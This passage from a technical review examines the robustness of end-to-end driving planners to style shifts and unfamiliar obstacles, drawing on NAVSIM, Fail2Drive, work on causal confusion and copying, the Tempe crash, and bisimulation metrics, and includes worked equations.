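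In other comparisons, freezing the encoder lowered driving scores. Kirby and colleagues built a planner on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and tested it on ordinary NAVSIM scenes. It scored 84.4 with the encoder frozen, 88.4 with full fine-tuning and 90.0 with LoRA, which trains small additions to the network and leaves its original weights unchanged. Part of the gap arose because their design requires the encoder to compress each image into 16 short summaries, which a frozen network cannot learn to do well. When the planner received the full set of features, the gap between freezing and LoRA shrank to 2 points. LoRA might also preserve much of an encoder's robustness, but neither group tested it under new styles.

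*FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders on rare situations from Waymo's recordings, such as construction work during a public gathering. Its score gives up to 10 points for staying close to a reference path. An encoder from a large vision-language model scored 8.17 frozen and 8.13 fine-tuned, while a weaker encoder trained on ImageNet scored 7.39 frozen and 7.79 fine-tuned. Freezing therefore seems to help only if the encoder already represents what a driver needs.

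### Does the right path stay the same?

The navdream results depend on redrawing each scene without changing anything that matters to the driver. An image generator could move a kerb, erase a distant cyclist or change the colour of a traffic light. The planner would still be scored against the original recording, so it could lose points for failing to avoid something no longer in the picture.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe the change in geometry as negligible but do not measure it. Other work suggests that such images need checking. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), which edits driving scenes similarly, uses a vision-language model to filter out images with distorted geometry or inconsistent lighting. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), people judged whether edited images still showed the same road. An automatic check had wrongly accepted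 3 percent of the edited images and rejected 18 percent that were valid.

The DINOv3 planners lost at most 1 percent on the same redrawn images that the standard planners received, so the images must have kept nearly all the information needed for the score. Damaged images therefore can't explain most of the standard planners' losses.

Snow and rain raise a different problem, because they change what the car can do. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a braking distance of about

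$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the grip between tyres and road. At 14 metres per second, with $\mu = 0.7$ for dry tarmac, the distance is about 14 metres. With $\mu = 0.2$ for packed snow, it is 50 metres. The instructions for Flux asked for "slippery ground" in heavy rain and snow-covered ground in heavy snow. A careful driver would keep to the same lane in these scenes but slow down.

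NAVSIM's score does not reward this. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the simulator uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as two wheels that always roll in the direction they point. The tyres never slip, so the car brakes as well in a snowy scene as in a dry one. A planner that slows down for snow loses points for progress and gains little in return. On average, the DINOv3 planners made as much progress in the new styles as on the original images. Maintaining progress is correct at sunset, but on a slippery road it would be over-invariance that navdream would score highly.

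### From a four-second plan to a whole drive

The score also does not come from a closed-loop test. The planner never receives images from the positions its plan leads to, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues checked how well an earlier version of the score predicts closed-loop results in CARLA. Across eight planners, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.45 for the collision score alone, partly because all eight planners scored close to 100 on it. They also describe how small errors can compound. For example, a car that drives slightly too slowly misses a green light, falls behind schedule and eventually runs out of time. Their comparison used ordinary images, so it supports NAVSIM's ranking of planners but not its estimates of how much performance drops in new styles.

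NAVSIM's harder two-stage test comes closer to closed-loop testing. It adds images rendered from positions the car might reach after its first plan, and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* reports a strong correlation between the test's scores and closed-loop results. On this test, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that frozen DINOv3 raised DiffusionDrive's score from 27.1 to 33.1 and LTF's from 25.2 to 30.4. Training on extra styles helped LTF and GTRS-Dense about as much as DINOv3 did. However, the test did not include the redrawn styles.

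Steering errors on recorded images can be a poor guide to failures on the road. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a small network that turns camera frames into steering commands. They applied artificial noise, blur, weather and other effects to the frames, first on recordings and then live as a Volkswagen Passat drove along a public street at 20 km/h. Steering error on the recordings correlated with the failure rate on the road (0.56), but none of the five alterations with the largest errors was among the five that caused the most failures. Simulated raindrops changed the steering commands considerably, but the car still finished the route. A filter that exaggerates fine detail barely changed the commands on the recordings, but at full strength it led to a collision near the end of the route.

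Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the network with altered copies of its training images and tested it in real conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. On the wet road, the original network left the road in one run and hit something in another. Loss of grip is unlikely to explain this at that speed, especially since the retrained network completed its runs on the same surface.

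So the network was still robust after all of it was trained on driving, when the training images were varied enough. That variety may be why the retraining worked better than the extra styles in navdream, which added only five kinds of change. But the car trained and drove on the same 450-metre street, so it did not also have to cope with an unfamiliar road.

### Several changes at once

On a real drive, several conditions can change together. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, varied five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They classified each test by how many factors differed from training. Most of their policies learned from 14 drives recorded on rural roads among other cars on dry summer days.

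The tests were closed-loop and ran in VISTA, a simulator that re-renders real recordings from the car's current position. Each episode lasted 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or just under seven seconds. The policy succeeded if it reached the end without a failure such as colliding or leaving the road. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
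|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Vision transformer | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames at a time | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Frozen DINO features | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Frozen CLIP features | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Frozen BLIP-2 features | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. The CNN and the single-frame transformer succeeded every time in the training condition, so the first change caused most of their drop in success. Giving the transformer 16 frames at once, which might have helped it judge depth, made it less reliable.

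The policies with frozen features did much better, which agrees with the navdream results. However, they were compared with networks that learned visual features from a handful of drives, so the result shows the value of general pre-training but doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Some of these encoders are also slow. BLIP-2, which links an image encoder to a language model, took about 2.4 seconds per decision, compared with about 0.04 seconds for DINO. A car at 14 metres per second travels 33 metres in the time BLIP-2 takes.

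Among single changes, moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each lowered the success rate by about 31 percent of its original value, averaged across policies. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10 percent, and rain lowered it by 7 percent. Moving from rural to urban roads changes the street layout as well as the appearance, so it is not strictly an appearance shift.

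On an urban road at night, the measured loss was 28.6 percent, slightly less than for either change alone. Adding the two separate losses would give about 62 percent. If each change independently removed 31 percent of the successes, the combined loss would be $1 - 0.69^2$, or about 52 percent. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting at night makes edges easier to detect.

The results for one BLIP-2 policy make that explanation doubtful. It succeeded in 60.6 percent of episodes on dry urban roads by day and 84.8 percent at night, but it also reached 80.7 percent by day in the rain, when street lighting can't have helped. VISTA builds its scenes from recordings, so the rainy and night-time drives may have followed easier streets. Unlike navdream, the study doesn't show the same street under each condition.

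Other combinations were much worse than their parts. Performance fell 81 percent when the season changed from spring to summer and day changed to night. The opposite seasonal change, from summer to spring, lowered performance by 15 percent on its own, so adding the separate losses would have predicted a drop of about 46 percent. This comparison is rough because the direction of the seasonal change differs and the spring-trained policy had learned from five drives instead of 14. Still, the results don't support estimating the risk of a combination by adding up the losses from separate tests.

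The choice of training drives also mattered. Mallak and Maalouf report that average success rose by 11.8 percentage points when they went from five training drives to 14, but they also switched the training season from spring to summer in that comparison. With summer training in both cases, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4 to 57.2 percent. Variety helped too. When they added rural night drives to the BLIP-2 policy's training, its success rose even on urban roads by day, from 60.6 to 70.1 percent.

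## Driving among unfamiliar objects and misleading cues

Dusk alters every part of a camera image without moving the right path, but a fallen tree can completely change the right action while altering only a small part of the image. No training set contains every object that might end up in a road, so a planner has to react to something being in the way, whatever it looks like.

### One change at a time

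Tests in the CARLA simulator usually reuse the objects and layouts that planners trained on, so a planner can score well by memorizing them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduced a test that a planner should not be able to pass by memorization alone. It consists of 100 pairs of simulated routes, averaging 219 metres in length. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or just the ordinary road. The other has the same road, traffic and destination but one targeted change, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. The changes fall into 17 classes, and most affect a single object or a small group of objects, whereas Navdream redrew whole scenes and kept their layout. The tests are also closed-loop.

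The success rate is the share of routes that a car finishes in time without any infraction. The driving score gives credit for partial success. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, set out the formula, which for a single route is

$$\text{DS} = RC \times \prod_j p_j$$

where $RC$ is the percentage of the route completed and each $p_j$ is a penalty factor of at most 1 for one infraction. Suppose a collision has a factor of 0.6. A car that hits an obstacle, pushes past it and reaches the end scores 60, while a car that stops safely halfway and never moves again scores 50. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), which builds on Fail2Drive, also criticizes the way the driving score ranks agents that force their way past. By success rate, both cars fail. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two measures in a harmonic mean, $2 \cdot DS \cdot SR / (DS + SR)$, which is zero whenever no run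 succeeds.

Seven learned planners drove each route three times in the tests. The table shows their success rates in percent. One of the planners uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses.

| Planner | Main input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
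| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |

On average, the changes lowered the success rate by 22.8 percent of its original value. Nearly all the changed routes are solvable. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based driver, which has full access to the simulator's data, to cover the new situations, and it succeeded on 95.3 percent of the changed routes.

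Orion had the smallest fall, but it failed on almost half of the familiar routes. The detailed analysis covers only the last four planners in the table, which all had combined scores above 70 on familiar routes. The next table shows the percentage change in their combined scores, grouped by what the changed route required.

| The car has to | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
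| Do something it rarely or never did in training | −46.6 | −64.2 | −43.9 | −59.7 |
| Steer around an unfamiliar obstacle | −27.1 | −32.2 | −30.6 | −44.4 |
| Slow down or stop for an unfamiliar reason | −5.6 | −9.0 | −7.8 | −6.2 |
| Ignore something harmless | +4.1 | −5.9 | −2.2 | −13.7 |

With 100 pairs and 17 classes, each class has only about six pairs, so the results for single cases below rest on few routes.

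### Walls and blocked roads

In the wall scenario, a large wall stands across the road for 60 seconds and then disappears, so the car only has to stop and wait. In four of the five cases, the wall shows a full-size picture of a road. All four planners had combined scores of around 100 on the matching routes without a wall. With the wall, they scored 0, so no run succeeded.

The picture misled some planners. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture, and even correctly identified a car in it, which is a clear case of over-invariance. But every planner also failed at the fifth wall, which showed only bricks. PlanT 2.0 also scored 0, although it receives no images that could have misled it. TransFuser++ failed despite its LiDAR, which detects a flat surface regardless of what is printed on it.

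In another run, SimLingo reacted to the wall but crashed trying to change lanes around it. The planner had distinguished the wall from open road but chose the wrong response. CARLA's standard obstacles always leave a way past, so the training data showed cars steering around obstacles but never stopping to wait for a completely blocked road to clear.

Other routes had trucks, vans or hay bales across the whole road, with no misleading picture. On these routes, TransFuser++ lost 26.7 percent of its combined score, the smallest drop, and PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 percent, the largest. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed. The encoder had kept the information that the road was blocked, so more training of the planning layers could in principle correct this error.

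Pedestrians walking along the lane caused similar trouble. The car should follow at a distance or overtake safely, as it would with a slow vehicle. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87 percent of runs. It slowed down, but got too close and collided when the pedestrians paused. Its written description of the scene often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake the pedestrians, with mixed results.

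### Obstacles that trigger no reaction

Steering around an obstacle is a familiar action in CARLA, but the planners often failed to do it when the obstacle was new. With custom obstacles in their lane, HiP-AD, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had combined scores of 11 to 12, and TransFuser++ scored 23. The objects were large and plainly visible. In one example, an obstacle appears clearly in TransFuser++'s LiDAR data, but its detector missed it. Many of the new objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unfamiliar graphics style is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

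Changes to a construction site showed which cues the planners relied on. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the large warning sign and left the rest of the site in the road, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0 and SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones instead. Its score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the warning sign, even though it received true object positions as input.

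These planners had apparently learned to respond to a sign or a row of cones rather than to an obstacle in the lane. In training, the cue and the obstacle always appeared together. As with a missed stop sign, the error is over-sensitivity if we compare the altered site with the original, and over-invariance if we compare it with an empty lane.

Parked cars in CARLA normally sit at one angle. When the researchers turned them, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often still predicted the usual angle. TransFuser++ sometimes avoided the car anyway, because the path around it needed only a small adjustment. Perception errors therefore did not always cause driving errors, and crashes sometimes happened despite correct detections.

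### Animals, stop signs and mailboxes

The planners did much better on routes where the right response was to slow down or stop. Their combined scores there fell by an average of 7.2 percent. They were more likely to respond correctly to tall, long-legged animals, such as deer and zebras, than to other animals. HiP-AD often labelled these tall animals as pedestrians and placed the detection box around their legs. Both HiP-AD and TransFuser++ frequently missed or misclassified animals with less human shapes, such as pigs and crocodiles.

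In CARLA's standard scenarios, emergency vehicles cross junctions in front of a car that has priority. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car did the same. They seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles take someone else's right of way, although the other vehicle's movement should have been enough reason to brake.

Covering part of each stop sign with snow, stickers or other textures caused few problems. Unlike the stickers used in attacks on signs, these textures were not designed to fool a particular network. Three of the four planners were unaffected, including PlanT 2.0, which doesn't see the textures because it receives each stop sign as a box marking the stopping line. SimLingo still recognized the signs, but its rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 percent because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalizes.

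The planners also mostly ignored things that did not matter, including construction sites in another lane, crowds standing on the pavement, and posters of a running child or a red traffic light. The main exception was PlanT 2.0, which swerved around a construction site outside its path and a mailbox on the centre line, perhaps because the mailbox stood where a traffic cone might. SimLingo often slowed and prepared to change lanes for a construction site beside the road, but usually drove on.

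A good score on harmless objects is reassuring only if the planner also reacts to dangerous ones. A planner that ignored everything unfamiliar would pass nearly all the routes with harmless objects but would hit unfamiliar obstacles in its lane. HiP-AD, for example, did slightly better with harmless objects than without them, but had a combined score of only 11 on the custom obstacles.

### Shortcuts without a camera

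PlanT 2.0 is a useful control because it doesn't have to recognize anything in an image. The simulator gives it a simple map and the true position, size, orientation, speed and type of nearby objects. Its combined score still fell by 25.0 percent, a larger drop than for any planner that uses sensors. Poor vision can't explain this drop, so planners can also learn shortcuts in their patterns of action.

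In *PlanT 2.0*, an earlier paper, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for such patterns by changing one part of a driving planner's input at a time. The planner had learned from about 500,000 examples of a rule-based expert's driving. When they moved a construction site out of the car's lane, the planner still planned to swerve. When they moved the car closer to an obstacle, it planned the same gradual lane change, because the expert's lane changes had hardly varied, and the car would have hit the obstacle.

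The car's own angle to the road was another misleading cue. The expert waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic before pulling out to pass an obstacle, so in the recordings a car that has pulled out always has a clear road. PlanT 2.0 learned to treat the angle as a sign that it could go. When the researchers turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees while traffic was still coming, the model's planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The data contained no examples of abandoning an overtaking manoeuvre, because the expert never had to.

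Some of PlanT 2.0's failures came from gaps in its input. For example, the input omits roadside fences, and the car repeatedly scraped along them when oncoming vehicles strayed into its lane. But the input did include the oncoming traffic that the planner ignored after turning out.

### Causal confusion

The car's angle results from the expert's decision to pass and is not a reason for it. A planner that learns by imitation cannot easily distinguish results from reasons, because it is trained only to predict what the expert did. Researchers call the resulting error causal confusion, in which the policy bases its action on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. Unlike goal misgeneralization, causal confusion need not involve a wrong goal.

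*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera's view includes the dashboard, the light predicts braking perfectly in the recordings, so a policy may learn to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives by itself, the dashboard light comes on only after it brakes, so it never starts to brake at a red traffic light.

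The copycat problem is the same error spread over time. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and learns from 100 seconds of driving, or 1,000 decisions. The human driver switches between driving and braking ten times. A policy that simply repeats the last action,

$$\pi(a_{t-1}) = a_{t-1},$$

is right 990 times out of 1,000. Another policy looks at the traffic lights and other cars but misjudges 30 of the 1,000 frames. Ordinary imitation training would prefer the first policy, because it makes fewer errors. But its ten errors are the ten moments at which the driver had to react to something.

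The copying policy would look excellent in a test on recordings, because each time it misses a change, the recording supplies the driver's true action at the next step and the policy is right again. Each missed change lowers its score by a tenth of a percent. On the road, the policy copies its own last action instead of the driver's, so it never recovers from a missed change. It never moves if it starts from a standstill with the brake on, and it never brakes if it starts while driving.

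A few past frames or the car's speed will often reveal the policy's last action, even if the policy doesn't receive that action directly. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case in driving, in which a policy that receives the speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained agents to copy human players in 15 Atari video games, once on the ordinary screen and once on a screen that also displayed the player's previous action. The extra information lowered the agents' average score in all 15 games. In *Qbert*, the average fell from 8,646 to 3,597.

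Developers can withhold the misleading input, but it may also carry information the planner needs. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's speed out of PlanT 2.0 because including it caused causal confusion and worsened the driving overall. Without it, the planner seems to have inferred its speed from the speed limit. When they raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a pedestrian ahead, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian, as though the car were already going faster and needed more room to brake.

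Guo, Dong and colleagues found a case where withholding the input worked well. They train a small network to correct the actions of a large robot model by learning from a human operator who takes over when the robot goes wrong. If the large model's action is $a_b$ and the operator's is $a_h$, the correction to learn is

$$\Delta = a_h - a_b.$$

If the small network receives $a_b$ as an input, this task is provably equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. The network can cancel $a_b$ exactly, which makes the large model's skill useless. More data would not help, because cancelling is a correct solution to the training problem. The proposed method withholds $a_b$ from the small network. With two hours of human data, it raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 percent.

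Guo, Dong and colleagues note that some researchers attribute these failures to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. In covariate shift, a policy's errors carry it into situations that the expert's recordings do not cover. Both contribute in the copying example, because the recordings favour copying and the feedback from the car's own actions turns one error into many. Asking the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches addresses both problems, but it is expensive.

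### Testing for copying, and correcting it

To test whether a planner copies its past motion, one can keep that motion the same and change what the planner should do next. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) did this in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* by taking the first second of real drives from Waymo's recordings and adding new destinations. For example, if the original driver went straight, a new version might require a left turn, which a planner that mainly extends its past motion will miss.

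They tested an imitation planner that predicts six possible paths. With the original destinations, it followed the path it rated most likely and completed 51.0 percent of the drives. With the enlarged set of destinations, it completed 30.8 percent, even though they always chose the path that ended nearest the goal. They then used the planner's features to train a policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of similarity to a human driver. The table shows how the drives ended, in percent.

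| Training | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

The combined policy reached more goals, but the share of drives that ended in a collision or off the road doubled, from 24.5 to 49.1 percent. Increasing the penalties for these outcomes fivefold did not lower that share. Reinforcement learning may have reduced the copying, but this experiment does not show that it made the car safer. Part of the gain in goals reached may also have come from giving the combined policy the destination as an input, while the imitation planner could only choose from its six predictions.

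Banayeeanzade and colleagues used eye-tracking to record where a human driver looked, then penalized the network during training whenever its strongest activity fell in different parts of the image. The trained network does not need an eye-tracker. In the CARLA simulator, this method raised the driving score by 8.2 percent on routes from the training data and by 8.5 percent under new combinations of weather and light. It addresses misleading objects within an image, but the researchers say it does not address copying over time. Drivers can also look at things that don't matter.

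Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame the human paths themselves, which contain small deviations that nothing in the scene explains. They replaced points on these paths with nearby points on the lane's centre line, and penalized plans that overlapped with the predicted positions of other vehicles. Their planner achieved a driving score of 78.1 and a success rate of 48.6 percent on Bench2Drive, a widely used set of short CARLA routes. Both results were well above those of the same design trained by imitation alone. But Bench2Drive mostly measures performance in familiar kinds of situation. SimLingo scored 85.1 on it, yet its success rate fell by almost a third on Fail2Drive's changed routes.

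### Does explaining the scene in words help?

A planner that describes the scene before acting might be less likely to rely on a misleading cue. Ling and colleagues tested this by running SimLingo on Bench2Drive with and without its written reasoning. The reasoning improved driving on 14.5 percent of routes, made it worse on 23.6 percent and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small network to decide at each frame whether SimLingo should write anything, and this selective use raised its success rate from 67.3 to 76.2 percent. A network trained for one planner worked less well on another.

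Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained vision-language models on accident videos to work out what would have happened without the cause of the accident, and then to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Adding the first step made the models more cautious in general. One model's accuracy rose from 21.7 to 45.7 percent in cases that required stopping, but fell from 59.3 to 45.1 percent in cases where the car should have kept its speed.

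Oh and Lee also hid objects in the videos. People changed their decisions only when the hidden object caused the danger, whereas the models changed theirs at similar rates whether or not it did. The reasoning step did not change which parts of the image the models attended to. A sensible explanation from a planner is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason caused its decision.

### Misleading cues in real recordings

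Much of this evidence comes from CARLA, a simulator with limited graphics and repetitive scenarios, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over directly to real roads. Tests on recorded traffic suggest that the problem also occurs outside simulators. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, by deleting one detected road user at a time and measuring how far the planned path moved. They compared each change in path with a separate estimate of whether the road user could physically affect the car, based mainly on the road user's position and type and the time to a possible collision.

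On average, relevant road users moved the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones, but in individual frames the most influential irrelevant one could move it as much as a real hazard. When Guo, Chen and colleagues removed the irrelevant road users that had too much influence, the plan's distance from the human driver's path, which is the usual measure of error, changed by less than 0.1 metres. A developer who watched only that measure would hardly notice whether the planner relied on them. However, the audit depends on estimating relevance correctly. For example, a parked van outside the car's path may matter because it could hide a child.

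In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict where road users will go next. Human annotators had marked which road users affected the recording car's behaviour. Navarro and colleagues deleted the others, which should not change the prediction for that car. For Wayformer, one of the networks, the final position error of its best prediction rose from 2.43 metres on ordinary scenes to 2.94 metres on the altered ones. But the altered scenes had originally contained the most background traffic, so they may have been harder for other reasons.

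### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. The Board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and it also criticized Uber's safety procedures.

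The crash resembles the Fail2Drive cases in which a planner had data about an obstacle but did not respond correctly because the situation did not fit a familiar pattern. This comparison is an inference, and it is limited because Uber's system had separate parts for detection, prediction and planning, and some of the faults lay in rules engineers had written. The investigators' findings also cover only the labels the software assigned and how it used them, so they do not establish which objects its networks represented as similar.

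## Computing a distance from consequences

If we know the reward for each action and the probability of each next state, we can calculate how far apart two states are in their consequences without looking at an image. The standard method is the bisimulation metric, which grew out of an older test of whether two states are equivalent.

### Sorting states into groups

Bisimulation sorts states into groups. Two states belong to the same group if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group. The two states can therefore lead to different states within the same group. For example, a sunny road that leads to more sunny road can be equivalent to a snowy road that leads to more snowy road.

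Suppose a car has only one action, driving on, and can be in five states:

- A, a sunny road, gives a reward of 1 and leads back to A.
- B, a snowy road, gives 1 and leads back to B.
- C, the printed wall, gives 0 and leads to T.
- D, the road just before the wall, gives 1 and leads to C.
- T, the end of the trip, gives 0 forever.

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first published in 2004) describes a procedure for finding the groups. It starts with all the states together and splits them by reward, which separates A, B and D from C and T. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group. D leads to the group that contains the wall, while A and B stay where they are, so D gets its own group. No further split is needed, and the final groups are {A, B}, {D} and {C, T}. The wall shares a group with the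 end of the trip because neither leads to any more reward.

Giving every state its own group would also satisfy the definition, so two states count as bisimilar if they share a group in the coarsest sorting that satisfies it.

The test is all or nothing, which makes it too strict for most uses. Suppose two stretches of road both give a reward of 1, and the car next hits the wall with probability 0.100 from the first and 0.101 from the second. Otherwise it reaches the sunny road. The test separates these two stretches as completely as it separates the sunny road from the wall. Ferns and colleagues point out that such probabilities usually come from experiments or rough estimates, so a small correction to one number can split a group.

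### From a test to a distance

Ferns and colleagues replaced the test with a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and grows gradually as they diverge. As Zhang and colleagues state the definition, the distance between states $s$ and $t$ is

$$d(s,t) = \max_{a} \Big[ (1-c)\,\big|r(s,a) - r(t,a)\big| + c\, W\big(P(s,a), P(t,a); d\big) \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability distribution over the next state. The constant $c$, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much the future counts compared with the present. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do the distances.

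The remaining term, $W$, is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. It is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the distance $d$ between the states it moves between. Suppose one road leads to A with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1, while another leads to A with probability 0.7 and to C with probability 0.3. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 0.2 from A to C, so $W = 0.2 \times d(\text{A},\text{C})$. If both next states are certain, $W$ is the distance between them.

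A simpler measure, total variation, compares the probabilities state by state and ignores how similar the states are. It would place the successors of the sunny and snowy roads at the maximum distance of 1, because A never leads to B and B never leads to A. With $W$, moving sand from A to B adds nothing to the distance if the two roads are equivalent. Ferns and colleagues found that a version based on total variation was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute on a small grid. But when future rewards counted heavily, this version jumped from merging almost no states to merging all of them as the tolerance for merging was raised.

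The definition is circular, because $W$ depends on the distance it helps to define. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) proves that it still has exactly one solution. To find it, we can set every distance to zero, calculate the right-hand side for every pair of states, put the results back in and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by $c$. With $c = 0.9$, 44 rounds bring every distance to within 0.01 of its true value.

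### The sunny road and the printed wall

In the five-state example, the car has one action, and each state always leads to the same next state. With $c = 0.9$, the formula reduces to 0.1 times the difference in reward plus 0.9 times the distance between the next states.

The sunny and snowy roads give the same reward, and each leads back to itself:

$$d(\text{A},\text{B}) = 0.1 \times |1-1| + 0.9 \times d(\text{A},\text{B})$$

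Only $d(\text{A},\text{B}) = 0$ satisfies this equation, however different the two roads look.

To compare the sunny road with the wall, we first need its distance from the end of the trip, where the wall leads:

$$d(\text{A},\text{T}) = 0.1 \times |1-0| + 0.9 \times d(\text{A},\text{T}), \quad \text{so} \quad d(\text{A},\text{T}) = 1$$

$$d(\text{A},\text{C}) = 0.1 \times |1-0| + 0.9 \times d(\text{A},\text{T}) = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1$$

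The sunny road and the road just before the wall give the same reward now, but they lead to A and C:

$$d(\text{A},\text{D}) = 0.1 \times |1-1| + 0.9 \times d(\text{A},\text{C}) = 0.9$$

A distance based only on immediate rewards would be zero here. This formula accounts for the crash because it includes the distance between the next states. If the car were $k$ steps from the wall, its distance from the open road would be $0.9^k$, which shrinks as fast as a discounted penalty for the crash. To separate such scenes in time to avoid the crash, a metric needs a $c$ close to 1.

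A real car can also brake. Suppose braking on any of the roads gives a reward of 0 and leaves the car where it is. For A and D, the expression in brackets is then $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for braking and 0.9 for driving on. The formula takes the maximum, so the distance is still 0.9. One action with different outcomes is enough to make the distance between two states greater than zero, even if every other action works equally well in both.

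### What a small distance guarantees

Ferns and colleagues prove that states close together in this metric have similar optimal values. The optimal value $V^*$ is the expected return under the best policy. If $c$ is at least as large as the discount factor $\gamma$,

$$(1-c)\,\big|V^*(s) - V^*(t)\big| \le d(s,t)$$

The proof works because value has the same recursive structure as the distance. Two states can differ in value only through their immediate rewards or the values of their next states, and the metric has a term for each.

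In the example with one action and a discount factor of 0.9, the sunny road (A) has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the road before the wall (D) has a value of $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, and the wall (C) has a value of 0. The values of A and D differ by 9, and $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$, which is the distance between them. The values of A and C differ by 10, and $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which is also their distance.

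Without the condition on $c$, the inequality can fail. With $c = 0.5$ and the same discount factor, the distance between A and D would be 0.5, but the left-hand side would be $0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$. The metric would discount the crash more steeply than the agent does, so a small distance would no longer guarantee similar values.

The bound lets us group states safely. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that if two states are both within $\epsilon$ of the same reference state, their optimal values differ by less than $2\epsilon/(1-c)$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $c = 0.9$, the values differ by less than 1, on a scale where a perfect drive is worth 10.

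Luo, Ni and colleagues prove in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) that the metric also ignores irrelevant detail. They consider observations that combine a relevant state with noise, such as passing clouds, that changes by itself and affects neither the reward nor the relevant state. Two observations with the same relevant state are always at distance zero, because their rewards match under every action and we can pair their possible next observations so that each pair again shares a relevant state. "Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the reward, so the metric would also ignore a cyclist whose safety the reward omits.

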